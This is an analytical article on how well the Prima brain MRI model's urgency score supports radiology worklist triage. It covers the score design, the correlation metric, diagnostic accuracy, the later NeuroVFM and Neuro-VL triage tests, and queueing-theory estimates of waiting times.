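With a weight of 0.5, the first two scans tie, but a radiologist would treat them very differently because one patient has an even chance of an emergency and the other has almost none. The third scan is a clearer problem. If small vessel disease counts as medium, the rule would put a patient who certainly has it ahead of one with a 30% chance of a subdural hematoma. Most radiologists would surely want to read the scan with the possible hematoma first.

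A weight of 0.1 fixes this order, but then medium scans wait almost as long as normal ones. The right weight depends on how much harm a delay does at each urgency level, which is a medical judgment that the head can't learn from the acuity labels. A hospital could set the weight itself without retraining the model if it had access to all three probabilities.

Under either rule, a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of an emergency. With a weight of 0.5 for medium acuity, it could come from an 80% chance of high and a 20% chance of normal, or from a 60% chance of high and a 40% chance of medium. This makes little difference for sorting a queue, but a hospital that wants to phone doctors about likely emergencies should use the probability of high acuity instead.

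Such rules are also only as reliable as the probabilities they use. Neural networks are often overconfident, giving a probability of 0.95 to predictions that are right much less than 95% of the time. Lyu and colleagues found that the confidence of Prima's diagnostic predictions matched their accuracy well, but they don't report checking this for the acuity head.

"Normalized" could also mean rescaling the scores so that the lowest in the test year becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. That would not change the order of the scans, but a hospital would have to fix the scale in advance, and a new scan could then score outside the old range.

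### Images without the patient's history

Lyu and colleagues describe the acuity head's input as the encoder's output, and they list worklist prioritization among the tasks Prima can perform from MRI studies alone. The head does not receive the patient's symptoms, medical history or reason for the scan.

Diagnosis is the only task for which the paper tests combining medical history with images. The researchers used a language model to extract the history and the reason for the scan from each radiology report. They converted this text into 1,536 numbers, added them to the 10,240 from the images and trained a new diagnosis head on the result. The average AUROC rose from 90.1% to 92.1%. In University of Michigan Health's press release, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI*, Samir Harake, one of the paper's first authors, described the benefit more broadly, saying that Prima combines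 medical history with images, which improves performance "across a broad range of prediction tasks".

The publication history also suggests that the urgency result didn't use clinical history. Lyu and colleagues reported the correlation of 0.69 for urgency in their first preprint, before they added the test with clinical history. The December revision has the same correlation and confidence interval.

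The head gets a little indirect information about why the patient had the scan, because the encoder receives the names of the study and its sequences. A doctor who suspects a pituitary tumor orders a different study from one who is looking for the source of seizures. But the names seem to add little. The average AUROC for diagnosis fell from 90.1% to 89.3% without study names and to 89.9% without sequence names.

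Clinical history could help a model judge urgency in two ways. It could make the diagnosis more certain, as when sudden weakness on one side makes a faint bright spot more likely to be a stroke. It could also show how much a diagnosis matters now. For example, the clinical history in the report on the 73-year-old man with a stable metastasis mentions his known brain metastases, so a radiologist who reads it knows that the tumor is not a new finding.

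Adding the history to Prima's acuity head would probably provide only the first benefit, because known and newly discovered metastases have the same acuity label. The head could learn that the word "known" indicates a less urgent scan only if the two had different labels.

A live system would also need another source for the history, because the researchers extracted it from finished radiology reports, which don't exist yet when a scan joins the worklist. The doctor's order usually contains similar information, but it may be shorter or less accurate than what the radiologist later wrote.

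### Why "stable" disappeared from the training text

The encoder learned from shortened reports, from which GPT-3.5 had removed sizes and comparisons with earlier scans. The instructions given to GPT-3.5 named words such as "stable", "progression", "previous" and "improved".

As a result, a new metastasis and one that hasn't changed for two years could have identical descriptions. Training pulled the vectors of both scans toward the same text and didn't teach the encoder to distinguish them. The encoder may still distinguish them if the images differ, for instance because the new tumor has more swelling around it, but swelling is only a rough clue to whether a tumor is new.

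A radiologist can often judge the age of a finding from a single scan, whereas judging whether it has changed requires an earlier scan. A fresh stroke is bright on diffusion-weighted images and fades over the following weeks, and blood changes its appearance on MRI as it breaks down. GPT-3.5 did not have to remove words that describe a finding's age. In the report on the man with the metastasis, for example, it kept the word "chronic" in the description of his small vessel disease. The encoder could therefore have learned to distinguish fresh blood from old blood, but it is doubtful that the acuity head uses this information, since its labels put fresh and old subdural hematomas at the same level.

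Removing sizes probably did less damage. A large hematoma or tumor often pushes on the brain, and radiologists report that pressure separately, so the shortened reports could still include "mass effect" or "midline shift" even without the word "large". Size is also visible in the images, because a larger lesion fills more blocks.

Lyu and colleagues had good reasons to shorten the reports. Prima's average AUROC for diagnosis was 90.1% when they trained it on the shortened reports and 87.5% when they trained it on the full text. But the full reports also contained descriptions of the scanning technique, normal findings and each radiologist's habits of wording, so the test can't show whether removing the comparison words helped.

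Giving the acuity head the 10,240 numbers from the patient's previous study as well as those from the new one could help Prima tell new findings from old ones. The head would also need acuity labels that separate growing tumors from stable ones. A language model could extract these labels from the original reports, which still contain the comparisons that GPT-3.5 removed.

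## How closely the predictions matched the labels

Lyu and colleagues tested Prima's urgency prediction on a year of scans taken after the training data ended. The priority score had a correlation of 0.69 with the acuity level, so scans with a higher level generally got a higher score. The correlation does not measure how many urgent scans Prima rated too low, which matters most for triage.

### The test year

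The test covered all 29,435 eligible brain MRI studies from June 1, 2023, to May 30, 2024, though Healthcare Purchasing News reported "more than 30,000". Lyu and colleagues write that they included patients "without exclusion", but they applied the training set's entry criteria, so each study still needed a radiology report and at least two usable sequences. The test ran offline on stored images, all from Michigan's archive, although Lyu and colleagues called it "prospective" in their first preprint.

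The researchers calculated that they needed at least 22,338 scans to compare Prima with an earlier model by Romane Gauriau and colleagues, which sorted brain MRIs into normal and abnormal with an AUROC of 78%. They based the number of scans on this comparison rather than on urgency prediction. Their main measure of success was the average AUROC over the 52 diagnoses. They describe no target for urgency, such as a minimum share of high-acuity scans that Prima had to identify.

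They also split the data by date, not by patient, so some people have scans in both the training and test sets. Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, used nearly the same test year from the same archive and found that 34.7% of the MRI patients in that year also had scans in the training period. A model could recognize a returning patient's brain and repeat what it had learned from the earlier report. Kondepudi and colleagues reran their diagnostic tests, which included Prima, without these patients and got much the same results. The overlap probably did little to inflate Prima's figures, although this check did not cover its urgency prediction.

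### What a correlation of 0.69 means

The Pearson correlation between Prima's scores and the labeled acuity levels was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.70. This correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if the score rises by the same amount with every step up in acuity, and 0 if there is no linear trend. The square of 0.69 is 0.48, so differences in acuity level account for about half of the variation in the scores. The confidence interval is narrow because the test included so many scans, but it allows only for chance, not for errors in the labels.

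To see what a correlation can hide, take 100 scans, of which 60 are normal, 30 medium and 10 high, and score the levels 0, 1 and 2. Four imaginary models each make a single kind of mistake:

| Model | Its only mistake | Correlation | Scans rated correctly | High scans rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rates 5 high scans normal | 0.77 | 95 of 100 | 5 of 10 |
| B | Rates 27 normal scans medium | 0.76 | 73 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
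| C | Rates all 10 high scans medium | 0.91 | 90 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| D | Rates all 30 medium scans normal | 0.75 | 70 of 100 | 10 of 10 |

Models A and B have almost the same correlation, but A sends half of the urgent scans to the back of the queue, while B only mixes some normal scans in with the medium ones. The share of scans rated correctly is even more misleading, since it makes A look far better than B.

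Model C has the highest correlation of the four even though it can't recognize any emergencies, while Model D has the lowest even though it puts every emergency first. When most scans are normal and few are urgent, the correlation depends mainly on how well a model tells normal scans from abnormal ones. Much of Prima's 0.69 may come from that ability. Lyu and colleagues could have tested this by giving the same scans to a model that only separates normal from abnormal, such as Gauriau's, and comparing the correlations.

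Models with very different error rates can have the same correlation of 0.69. Among 1,000 scans with the same mix of levels, a model would get about 0.69 if its only mistake was to rate 65 of the 100 high-urgency scans as normal. It would get about the same correlation if it rated every high-urgency scan correctly and its only mistake was to rate 400 of the 600 normal scans as medium.

The correlation can also understate how well a model ranks scans. A model that scored every normal scan 0, every medium scan 0.1 and every high scan 1 would sort the worklist perfectly, but its correlation would be only 0.84, because 0.1 is not halfway between 0 and 1. Some of the gap between Prima's 0.69 and a perfect 1 may come from such uneven spacing, which doesn't affect the order of the worklist.

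### Which levels Prima confused

Confusion matrices show errors more directly. Lyu and colleagues published one for each of the three losses they tried. In the caption, they report that misclassification was rarest between normal and high, and call this the most important result for triage. It is reassuring, because rating an emergency as normal is the most dangerous mistake, and it makes it unlikely that Prima's errors resemble model A's.

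Prima could still resemble model C, which misses every emergency even though it never confuses normal with high. Neither the text nor the caption gives the share of high scans that Prima rated medium, which would settle this. If medium includes conditions as common as small vessel disease, an urgent scan rated medium could be queued behind many others.

"Rarest" is also a relative term. Suppose a model rates 3 of the 10 high scans high, 4 medium and 3 normal, and also rates 10 medium scans normal. Confusion between normal and high would be the rarest kind, with 3 errors, but 30% of the emergencies would still go to the back of the queue. The caption also combines errors in both directions, although rating a high scan normal may do much more harm than rating a normal scan high, which takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

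A confusion matrix is in one respect too strict for judging a worklist, because it counts only the most likely level for each scan. Suppose one scan has a 55% chance of being medium urgency and a 45% chance of being high, while another has a 55% chance of being medium and a 45% chance of being normal. The matrix counts both as medium. But if the score gives medium half the weight of high, the scans score 0.73 and 0.28, so a radiologist would still read the first scan much sooner.

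A hospital would benefit more from knowing what share of high-acuity scans end up in, say, the top tenth of the worklist. Anyone with the scores and labels could calculate this in minutes.

### Bleeds, strokes and infections

Prima's diagnostic results give indirect evidence about how well it recognizes emergencies. Lyu and colleagues grouped the 52 diagnoses into 15 categories and averaged the AUROC within each. These are some of the results:

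| Category | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Developmental disorders | 96.7% |
| Inflammatory diseases | 95.2% |
| Childhood tumors | 95.0% |
| Adult tumors | 92.3% |
| Strokes and other ischemic disease | 88.5% |
| Hemorrhages | 87.7% |
| Trauma | 86.6% |
| Infections | 85.0% |
| Cysts | 77.5% |

Prima averaged 90.1% across all 52 diagnoses, but it scored lower on bleeding, stroke, trauma and infection, the categories that account for many of the emergencies seen on brain MRI. It did best on conditions that seldom need same-day attention, such as malformations present from birth.

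An AUROC of 87.7% for hemorrhages would still leave a hospital with many missed hemorrhages or many false alarms. If the scores for scans with and without a hemorrhage followed bell curves of equal width, a hospital that accepted false alarms on 5% of scans without a hemorrhage would catch about half of the hemorrhages. It would catch 64% if it accepted false alarms on 10% of those scans, and 79% at 20%. Prima's real curves may have a different shape, but the trade-off would be similar.

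There are two reasons to expect better results for the most dangerous cases. First, GPT-4 may label a scan as hemorrhage when the radiologist only mentions traces of tiny old bleeds in passing, and these are much harder to detect than a large fresh bleed. Second, the acuity head does not need to name the disease. A scan with a large bleed often also shows swelling and a shift of the brain to one side, and any of these signs can raise the score.

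Prima also performed fairly well on incomplete studies. When the researchers removed all T2-weighted and FLAIR sequences, which show swelling and many other kinds of damage as bright areas, the AUROC fell by no more than about 3 percentage points for any diagnosis. The ten diagnoses with the largest drops included viral encephalitis (a brain infection), colloid cysts, large vessel strokes and brain abscesses.

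#### Scans from outside Michigan

Lyu and colleagues ran the diagnosis head on four public datasets without retraining it. Prima flagged 89.8% of the MRIs in a dataset of patients with acute stroke. In two collections of patients with brain metastases, from New York University and the University of California, San Francisco, it flagged 88.3% and 81.7%, respectively. The fourth dataset is the glioma collection that is probably the source of the "97.5% accuracy" headline.

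Like the glioma figure, these percentages are sensitivities, so they don't measure false alarms. To judge Prima's 89.8%, a reader would also need to know its false positive rate at the same cutoff on scans from similar hospitals.

A priority score would also help some other patients more than the stroke patients, because doctors usually suspect an acute stroke and order the scan as an emergency. Unexpected strokes on outpatient scans tend to be smaller and so harder to see.

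The outside tests covered only diagnosis. Lyu and colleagues describe no test of the acuity head on scans from another health system, where different scanner settings, patients and MRI ordering habits could affect its scores.

#### Where Prima failed

In the single-sequence tests, the most worrying failure for triage was that Prima struggled to find blood on a T2* sequence, which radiologists use to look for blood. The patient had a subarachnoid hemorrhage, or bleeding into the space around the brain. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the blood's dark appearance, and say computer vision systems often have trouble with dark objects.

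A dark appearance on T2-weighted images can't be the whole explanation, since Prima detects colloid cysts, which are also typically dark on these images. Blood spread thinly over the surface of the brain may be harder to detect than a round cyst in a predictable place.

Prima poorly located the strokes of a patient with a severe head injury and several hemorrhages, on a sequence that alternates between two kinds of diffusion image. The researchers say this problem is worse when a patient has several abnormalities, as many of the sickest patients do.

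Prima also missed a benign tumor of the hearing and balance nerve in a specialized inner-ear sequence that was uncommon in its training data. It generally had difficulty with sequences that show only part of the head. The researchers suspect this is because the network is given each block's position within the image but not which part of the anatomy the block shows.

These cases show some of the ways Prima can fail, but not how often it does. A hospital would want to know how often Prima fails on complete studies of patients with fresh bleeds.

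### Did the fairness tests cover urgency?

Lyu and colleagues tested whether Prima detects disease equally well in patients grouped by population density, region, day of the scan, sex, race, age, insurance, scanner manufacturer and other factors. They compared its sensitivity in each group with its sensitivity in the whole test population. They drew 200 patients from each, matched them by diagnosis, and repeated the draw 20 times. Prima's sensitivity was significantly lower in only one group, patients aged 34 to 61. The researchers suggest that this group may have more varied diagnoses than children and older adults.

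The analysis also covered combinations of demographic traits, such as sex and race, and particular groups of diseases. For strokes, the AUROC was 90% in women and 88% in men, a difference well within the margin of error.

All of these tests concern diagnoses. Lyu and colleagues do not describe comparing acuity errors between groups, so the paper does not show that Prima predicts urgency equally well for rural and urban patients. Its even performance on diagnosis makes a large gap in urgency prediction less likely, because both heads use the same 10,240 numbers, but the acuity head is a separate network that makes its own errors.

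A fairness test for urgency would also need a stricter standard than the one Lyu and colleagues use, which treats differences of less than 10 percentage points as too small to matter clinically. Suppose Prima recognized 85% of high-acuity scans overall but only 76% of those from the Upper Peninsula. The 9-point difference would fall below their threshold, even though Prima would miss 24% of high-acuity scans from the Upper Peninsula compared with 15% overall, a 60% higher rate.

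### NeuroVFM's triage tests

The lab ran a more informative test of triage with its next model, NeuroVFM. Kondepudi and colleagues trained its encoder to predict hidden parts of a scan from the visible parts, using 566,915 MRI and CT studies from Michigan without their reports. In a comparison of the two encoders on 74 MRI diagnoses, NeuroVFM's average AUROC was 92.5%, about 4 percentage points higher than Prima's.

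NeuroVFM has no acuity head. Triage instead takes two steps:

1. The encoder passes its output to a language model, which writes a short list of findings.
2. A general-purpose model, GPT-5 from OpenAI or Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, reads the findings and the reason for the scan. It then rates the study unremarkable, routine or urgent according to fixed criteria.

This is slower than computing a score directly, but a radiologist can see why the system rated a scan urgent. The reason for the scan also gives the system some of the context that Prima's acuity head lacks.

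#### 300 selected scans

For the first test, neuroimaging experts picked 300 studies, split equally between MRI and CT and among the urgency levels. Kondepudi and colleagues compared NeuroVFM with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote their findings directly from the images. NeuroVFM's findings led to the correct urgency level more often, by 11.0 percentage points over GPT-5 and 20.3 over Claude Sonnet 4.5. In detecting urgent findings, NeuroVFM led by 10.5 and 21.9 points, respectively.

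The differences almost certainly come from how well each model read the images. When given the radiologists' findings, the general-purpose models assigned the correct level more than 96% of the time.

The comparison was not quite even, because input size limits meant GPT-5 received at most 15 sequences per study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 4, while an average Michigan MRI has about 25. Kondepudi and colleagues found that increasing the number from 5 to 15 made little difference, so the limit probably doesn't explain the gap with GPT-5. It may explain more of the gap with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

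#### One week of real scans

The other test was prospective. From January 18 to 25, 2026, Kondepudi and colleagues generated findings for all 1,155 CT and MRI studies of the head and neck in the health system. (They list 601 MRIs and 544 CTs, which add up to 1,145.) The test was silent, meaning the results did not affect care.

This time, the researchers defined urgency in clinical terms, as findings that would reasonably call for escalation or intervention. GPT-5 screened the generated findings against a list of critical findings from the American Society of Neuroradiology and flagged any study that might contain one. Clinicians then decided whether each flagged study was urgent without knowing whether the text came from NeuroVFM, GPT-5 or a radiologist. They judged the radiologists' reports in the same way, and those decisions served as the ground truth. The results for NeuroVFM were as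 follows:

| | Urgent according to the radiologist's report | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated urgent from NeuroVFM's findings** | 134 | 13 |
| **Not rated urgent** | 21 | 987 |

With findings from NeuroVFM, the system correctly flagged 86.5% of urgent studies (95% confidence interval 81.0% to 91.6%) and wrongly flagged 1.3% of non-urgent ones. About nine in ten of the studies it flagged were urgent. With findings written by GPT-5, it missed roughly half of the urgent studies, almost four times as many as with NeuroVFM. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of urgent and non-urgent studies rated correctly, was 92.6% with NeuroVFM and 71.2% with GPT-5.

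The clinicians contributed to this result by removing false alarms. Of the 187 studies that the automatic screening flagged, 53 were not urgent, and the clinicians dismissed 40 of those 53. They could not catch the 21 missed cases, because NeuroVFM had left the critical finding out of its text and the screening model never flagged them.

The week's results are much easier to interpret than Prima's correlation, because a hospital can see from them how many emergencies the system would miss and how many false alarms it would raise. They don't show how Prima would have performed, because Kondepudi and colleagues did not include it in either triage test. The week's results also combine CT and MRI. CT is often the first scan in an emergency, and a fresh bleed is usually easy to see on it, so the sensitivity for MRI alone could be different.

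### Neuro-VL

*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* introduced the lab's newest model, Neuro-VL. It answers questions about a scan in ordinary language, so users can ask it how urgent a case is. The paper includes an acuity assessment among its sample outputs, but its scored tests don't include urgency. They cover locating, describing and diagnosing abnormalities, writing reports, and comparing scans over time.

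The introduction cites the papers on NeuroVFM and Prima as evidence that models trained on health system data can beat general-purpose models at triage. NeuroVFM did beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at triage, but the Prima paper does not support the claim, because Lyu and colleagues compared Prima with other models only on diagnosis. They could not include OpenAI's GPT models in that comparison because the models refused to diagnose MRI images.

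NeuroVFM's lead over general-purpose models may not have lasted either. On 17 sets of questions about location, appearance and diagnosis, Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, by an average of 15.9 percentage points and NeuroVFM by 23.0, so NeuroVFM scored about 7 points below GPT-5.4. The format put NeuroVFM at a disadvantage. It can't answer questions, so GPT-5.4 answered for it, using only the findings NeuroVFM had written. Even so, a hospital choosing a triage system today should not assume that NeuroVFM would still beat the best general-purpose models.

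Neuro-VL can also compare a scan with an earlier one, which Prima can't do. It correctly answered 87.5% of questions about what had changed between two scans, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, and 96.9% of questions about whether the disease was getting better or worse, compared with 86.5% for GPT-5.4. A triage system with this ability could tell a growing metastasis from one that has been stable for years.

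The researchers also tested whether a misleading question could make a model report disease that wasn't there. Doctors often write the disease they fear on the order, so a triage system that simply agreed with them would rate many normal scans urgent. On 320 normal scans, GPT-5.4 avoided reporting a serious abnormality 87.7% of the time when the question was neutral, 64.1% when it assumed a disease, and 51.4% when it also named a location. Neuro-VL stayed above 95% in all three cases. With a neutral question and a misleading medical history, Neuro-VL scored between 94.4% and 99.7%, and GPT-5.4 between 73.4% and 89.1%.

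## How a priority score changes which scans are read first

A priority score shortens a patient's wait only if it changes which scan a radiologist opens next. Lyu and colleagues ran Prima on stored scans, so they have no waiting times to report. But researchers can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to predict how reordering a worklist would affect waiting times. Several hospitals have also tried other AI systems on real worklists, mostly to find bleeding on head CT.

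### Three ways to use a score

A hospital could rank the worklist strictly by score, so that the radiologist always opens the scan with the highest one. But then even differences too small to mean anything would affect the order. A scan that scores 0.62 would go ahead of one that scores 0.61 and has been waiting since yesterday. A high score can also mean that an abnormality is easy to see, even if it isn't urgent. Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Automated triaging of head MRI examinations using convolutional neural networks*, simulated AI triage at two London hospitals and decided against ranking by probability because an obvious but less urgent abnormality could have overtaken an urgent one that was harder to recognize.

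A priority score can be used to flag every scan above a cutoff. Radiologists then read flagged scans before unflagged ones, starting with the oldest in each group. Prima's three acuity levels would give three such groups. Small differences in score don't affect the reading order unless they put scans on opposite sides of a cutoff, in which case the scan just below it waits behind every scan in the group above.

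The mildest option is to leave the queue unchanged and add a flag, such as a mark beside the scan or a pop-up on the radiologist's screen. The radiologist then decides whether to open the scan early. A wrong flag does little damage, but flagging has no effect if the radiologist overlooks the flag or prefers to work through the list in order.

The hospital must also decide how to combine the score with a scan's order status. If the score only sorts scans within each class, an outpatient with a subdural hematoma moves to the front of the outpatient scans but stays behind every emergency and inpatient scan. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, let its software promote scans between classes. When the software detected a bleed on a "routine" head CT, it changed the scan's priority to "stat", meaning it needed to be read at once (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, *Advanced machine learning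 in action*, 2018). A rule like this, which only raises priority, suits Prima too. An intensive care patient whose MRI looks normal would keep the priority the doctor asked for, although promoted outpatients might occasionally be read first.

### Where the waiting goes

Suppose one radiologist reads all the scans in a queue. Scans arrive at random, 3.6 per hour on average, and take an average of 15 minutes to read. That makes 54 minutes of work per hour, so the radiologist is busy 90% of the time. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, so most scans take less than the average, but about 5% take more than 45 minutes.

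The radiologist has enough time for all the scans, but a queue still forms because several scans sometimes arrive together or one takes an hour. The average wait depends on three quantities:

- λ is the arrival rate, here 0.06 scans per minute.
- ρ is the share of time the radiologist is busy, here 0.9.
- R is the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the scan already on the screen.

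R is half the arrival rate times the average of the squared reading times. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 minutes, that average is 2 × 15² = 450, so R = 0.06 × 450 / 2 = 13.5 minutes. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait before a scan is opened is:

wait = R / (1 − ρ) = 13.5 / 0.1 = 135 minutes

Now add software that flags scans for reading first. Suppose that 10% of scans are urgent and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. These error rates are assumptions for the example, not Prima's. The software flags 9% of all scans correctly and 4.5% wrongly, 13.5% in total. Reading the flagged scans takes up a share ρ_f = 0.135 × 0.9 = 0.1215 of the radiologist's time. The average waits are then:

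flagged wait = R / (1 − ρ_f) = 15.4 minutes

unflagged wait = R / ((1 − ρ_f) × (1 − ρ)) = 153.7 minutes

These are the two-group versions of formulas in Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They apply when the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one. A flagged scan waits only for the scan being read and any flagged scans ahead of it. An unflagged scan waits for everything already in the queue and any flagged scans that arrive while it waits.

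Some urgent scans are in the unflagged group because the software missed them. The average for all urgent patients is therefore a mixture, as Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) set out in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*:

urgent wait = sensitivity × flagged wait + (1 − sensitivity) × unflagged wait

In the example, this is 0.9 × 15.4 + 0.1 × 153.7 = 29.2 minutes, down from 135. For every 1,000 scans, the changes are as follows:

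| Group | Scans | Wait before | Wait after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent and flagged | 90 | 135 min | 15 min | −120 min |
| Urgent but missed | 10 | 135 min | 154 min | +19 min |
| Not urgent but flagged | 45 | 135 min | 15 min | −120 min |
| Not urgent and not flagged | 855 | 135 min | 154 min | +19 min |

The 135 flagged scans are each read about two hours sooner, and the other 865 each wait about 19 minutes longer. The average wait across all 1,000 is still 135 minutes, because the radiologist reads as many scans per day as before and any time one patient saves by moving up is added to the waits of the patients they pass. The average could change only if the software also changed how long scans take to read, or if flagged scans on average took more or less time to read than the rest.

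Reordering the scans is still worthwhile, because a reading two hours sooner can matter a great deal to someone with a fresh hematoma, while waiting 19 minutes longer hardly matters to someone with a normal scan. To shorten waits for everyone, a hospital needs more radiologist hours.

Interrupting the radiologist whenever a flagged scan arrives would help flagged patients a little more. In the example, their wait would fall to about 2 minutes, while unflagged scans would wait about 156 minutes. But the radiologist would have to stop partway through one scan and return to it later, and the formulas don't include the time this adds.

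#### Strict ranking in the same queue

Dividing the queue into ever smaller groups gives a strict ranking. If the scans ranked above a given scan take up a share x of the radiologist's time, that scan waits R / (1 − x)² on average. The top-ranked scan waits 13.5 minutes, the middle-ranked one about 45 minutes, and the bottom-ranked one 1,350 minutes (22.5 hours). The overall average is still 135 minutes.

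Strict ranking gives most patients a shorter wait than reading in order of arrival, but it makes the lowest-ranked patients wait longer. The lowest tenth of scans would wait about 12 hours on average. Few people would object to this for normal scans, but an urgent scan that the model badly misjudges would also be in this group. The same scan would wait about two and a half hours in a flagged-group system.

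#### Where to put the cutoff

In a busy queue, a false alarm delays other flagged patients by a few minutes, while a patient whose urgent scan is missed waits hours. A hospital should therefore accept more false alarms when prioritizing scans than it would for a diagnosis.

The table below shows roughly how much the cutoff could matter for a detector with an AUROC of 87.7%, Prima's average for hemorrhages. It uses the same queue and again assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The table does not describe Prima's acuity head, whose error rates could be better or worse.

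| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Flagged wait | Unflagged wait | Average urgent wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 15 min | 148 min | 81 min |
| 10% | 64% | 16 min | 157 min | 66 min |
| 20% | 79% | 18 min | 176 min | 51 min |
| 40% | 92% | 23 min | 227 min | 40 min |

The average wait for urgent patients stops improving at a false positive rate of around 50%. Beyond that, so many scans are flagged that a flag does little to move a scan up the queue, and flagging every scan brings the average wait back to 135 minutes. Mastrianni and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of stroke scans, where the benefit peaked at a false positive rate of about 20%.

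The setting with the best average wait can still be a bad choice. At 40%, the few urgent patients whom the software misses wait 227 minutes, an hour and a half longer than they would without it. Radiologists may also stop taking flags seriously if most flagged scans turn out to be normal.

### Why short queues leave little to gain

Reordering can't remove the wait for the scan already on the screen, only the wait for other scans in the queue. If the radiologist is busy half the time, a new scan often finds nothing ahead of it. The following table keeps the original error rates and changes only the workload:

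| Radiologist busy | Wait in order of arrival | Urgent wait with flags | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 min | 9 min | 6 min |
| 80% | 60 min | 19 min | 41 min |
| 90% | 135 min | 29 min | 106 min |
| 95% | 285 min | 47 min | 238 min |

The same software saves urgent patients 6 minutes in one department and nearly four hours in another. Thompson and colleagues (2023) also found that triage helps most in a busy, short-staffed department, and that it saves less time with two radiologists than with one. They estimate that it saves about an hour when a single radiologist is busy 80% of the time. That looks too high because, with their average reading time of 10 minutes, patients would wait only 40 minutes without any AI.

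A hospital study supports the general prediction. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, examined 11,252 chest CT scans from the University of Chicago, taken before and after the hospital introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. For patients with a clot, the average time to a first report changed as follows:

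| | Before AI | After AI | Saved (95% confidence interval) | Saving predicted by the queue model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 am to 5 pm | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

A new scan arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. Because of this difference, reading scans in priority order clearly saved time during working hours, but the researchers detected no saving at other times. In their model, adding a fourth radiologist nearly eliminated the working-hours saving.

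The agreement between the model and the data is less impressive than it looks, because the prediction depends heavily on how many radiologists were available, and the researchers didn't know the exact number. They chose three, from a typical range of three to four. They also discarded 5,327 scans because the report time came before the recorded end of the scan, evidently because staff had entered the end of the scan late. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it helps explain why earlier studies of software for lung clots disagreed. Thompson and colleagues list savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes, only the last of which was statistically significant.

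The largest listed reduction in reporting time was for unsuspected clots on scans done for other reasons. At one hospital, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, but another hospital found no significant change.

### Head MRI at two London hospitals

The simulation by Wood and colleagues is the closest test of what Prima's score might do, because it used brain MRI and real waiting times. Their model uses a single T2-weighted sequence and the patient's age to classify a scan as normal or abnormal. They trained it on 43,754 scans, and it had an AUROC of 0.943 on 800 other scans that neuroradiologists had labeled by looking at the images.

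They took every outpatient head MRI from 2018 at King's College Hospital (2,986 scans) and at Guy's and St Thomas' (1,875 scans), and replayed the year one day at a time:

1. The scans taken that day joined the queue, with those that the model rated abnormal ahead of those it rated normal. Within each group, the oldest scan came first.
2. The simulated radiologists read as many scans from the front of the queue as the real ones had reported that day.
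3. The researchers recorded how long each of those scans had waited.

The average waits, with standard deviations, were as follows:

| Hospital | Scans | Actual wait | Simulated wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy's and St Thomas' | Abnormal | 28 ± 22 days | 14 ± 23 days |
| Guy's and St Thomas' | Normal | 31 ± 21 days | 36 ± 40 days |
| King's College Hospital | Abnormal | 9 ± 7 days | 5 ± 7 days |
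| King's College Hospital | Normal | 10 ± 8 days | 15 ± 21 days |

The two-week gain is much larger than any found in the CT studies below because outpatient MRI waits were much longer to begin with. In practice, radiologists had reported abnormal scans only slightly sooner than normal ones, as expected if nobody knows which scans are abnormal before opening them.

Normal scans probably wait longer than the table suggests. About half of the scans at Guy's and St Thomas' were abnormal, so the average wait over all scans fell from 29.5 days to 25. Reordering alone can't lower the average if radiologists read the same number of scans each day. Perhaps scans still in the queue at the end of the year dropped out of the average, and most of those would have been rated normal. If abnormal scans waited 14 days, normal scans would have had to wait about 45 days, not 36, to keep the average at 29.5.

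"Abnormal" is also a broader category than "urgent". At King's College Hospital, it covered 67% of the scans, including those showing moderate small vessel disease or more brain shrinkage than is normal for the patient's age. With so many scans in the priority group, a patient with a new tumor could still have had a long queue ahead. Separating high from medium acuity, as Prima does, should help such patients more if Prima can tell the two levels apart.

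#### Scans that hospitals already read the same day

Wood and colleagues left inpatients out of the simulation because both hospitals must report inpatient head MRIs on the day of the scan, every day of the year. They expected only a modest benefit from adding an "emergency" category to their model, since British public hospitals must report emergency MRIs within 24 hours.

A priority score may help patients whose scans must be read the same day slightly more than estimated. A same-day rule still allows a patient with a brain abscess to wait from morning until evening, and a score could move that scan to the front of the day's list. But it would save hours at most, and doctors who suspect an emergency often call the radiologist anyway. The score could save days or weeks for outpatients whose scans show something nobody expected.

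### What happened when hospitals tried it

Live tests on brain scans have mostly involved hemorrhage on CT. Their results depend heavily on whether the software moved scans up the reading list or only marked them.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (2021) summarizes a study in which O'Neill and colleagues compared alerting radiologists to suspected hemorrhages with moving those scans up the worklist. When the software displayed a pop-up or flagged the scan on the list, neither waiting time nor turnaround time changed. When it moved the scans up the list, those with a suspected hemorrhage waited an average of 12.0 minutes and those without waited 15.5, after adjustment for the queue. Scans in every order class benefited, but routine ones benefited most.

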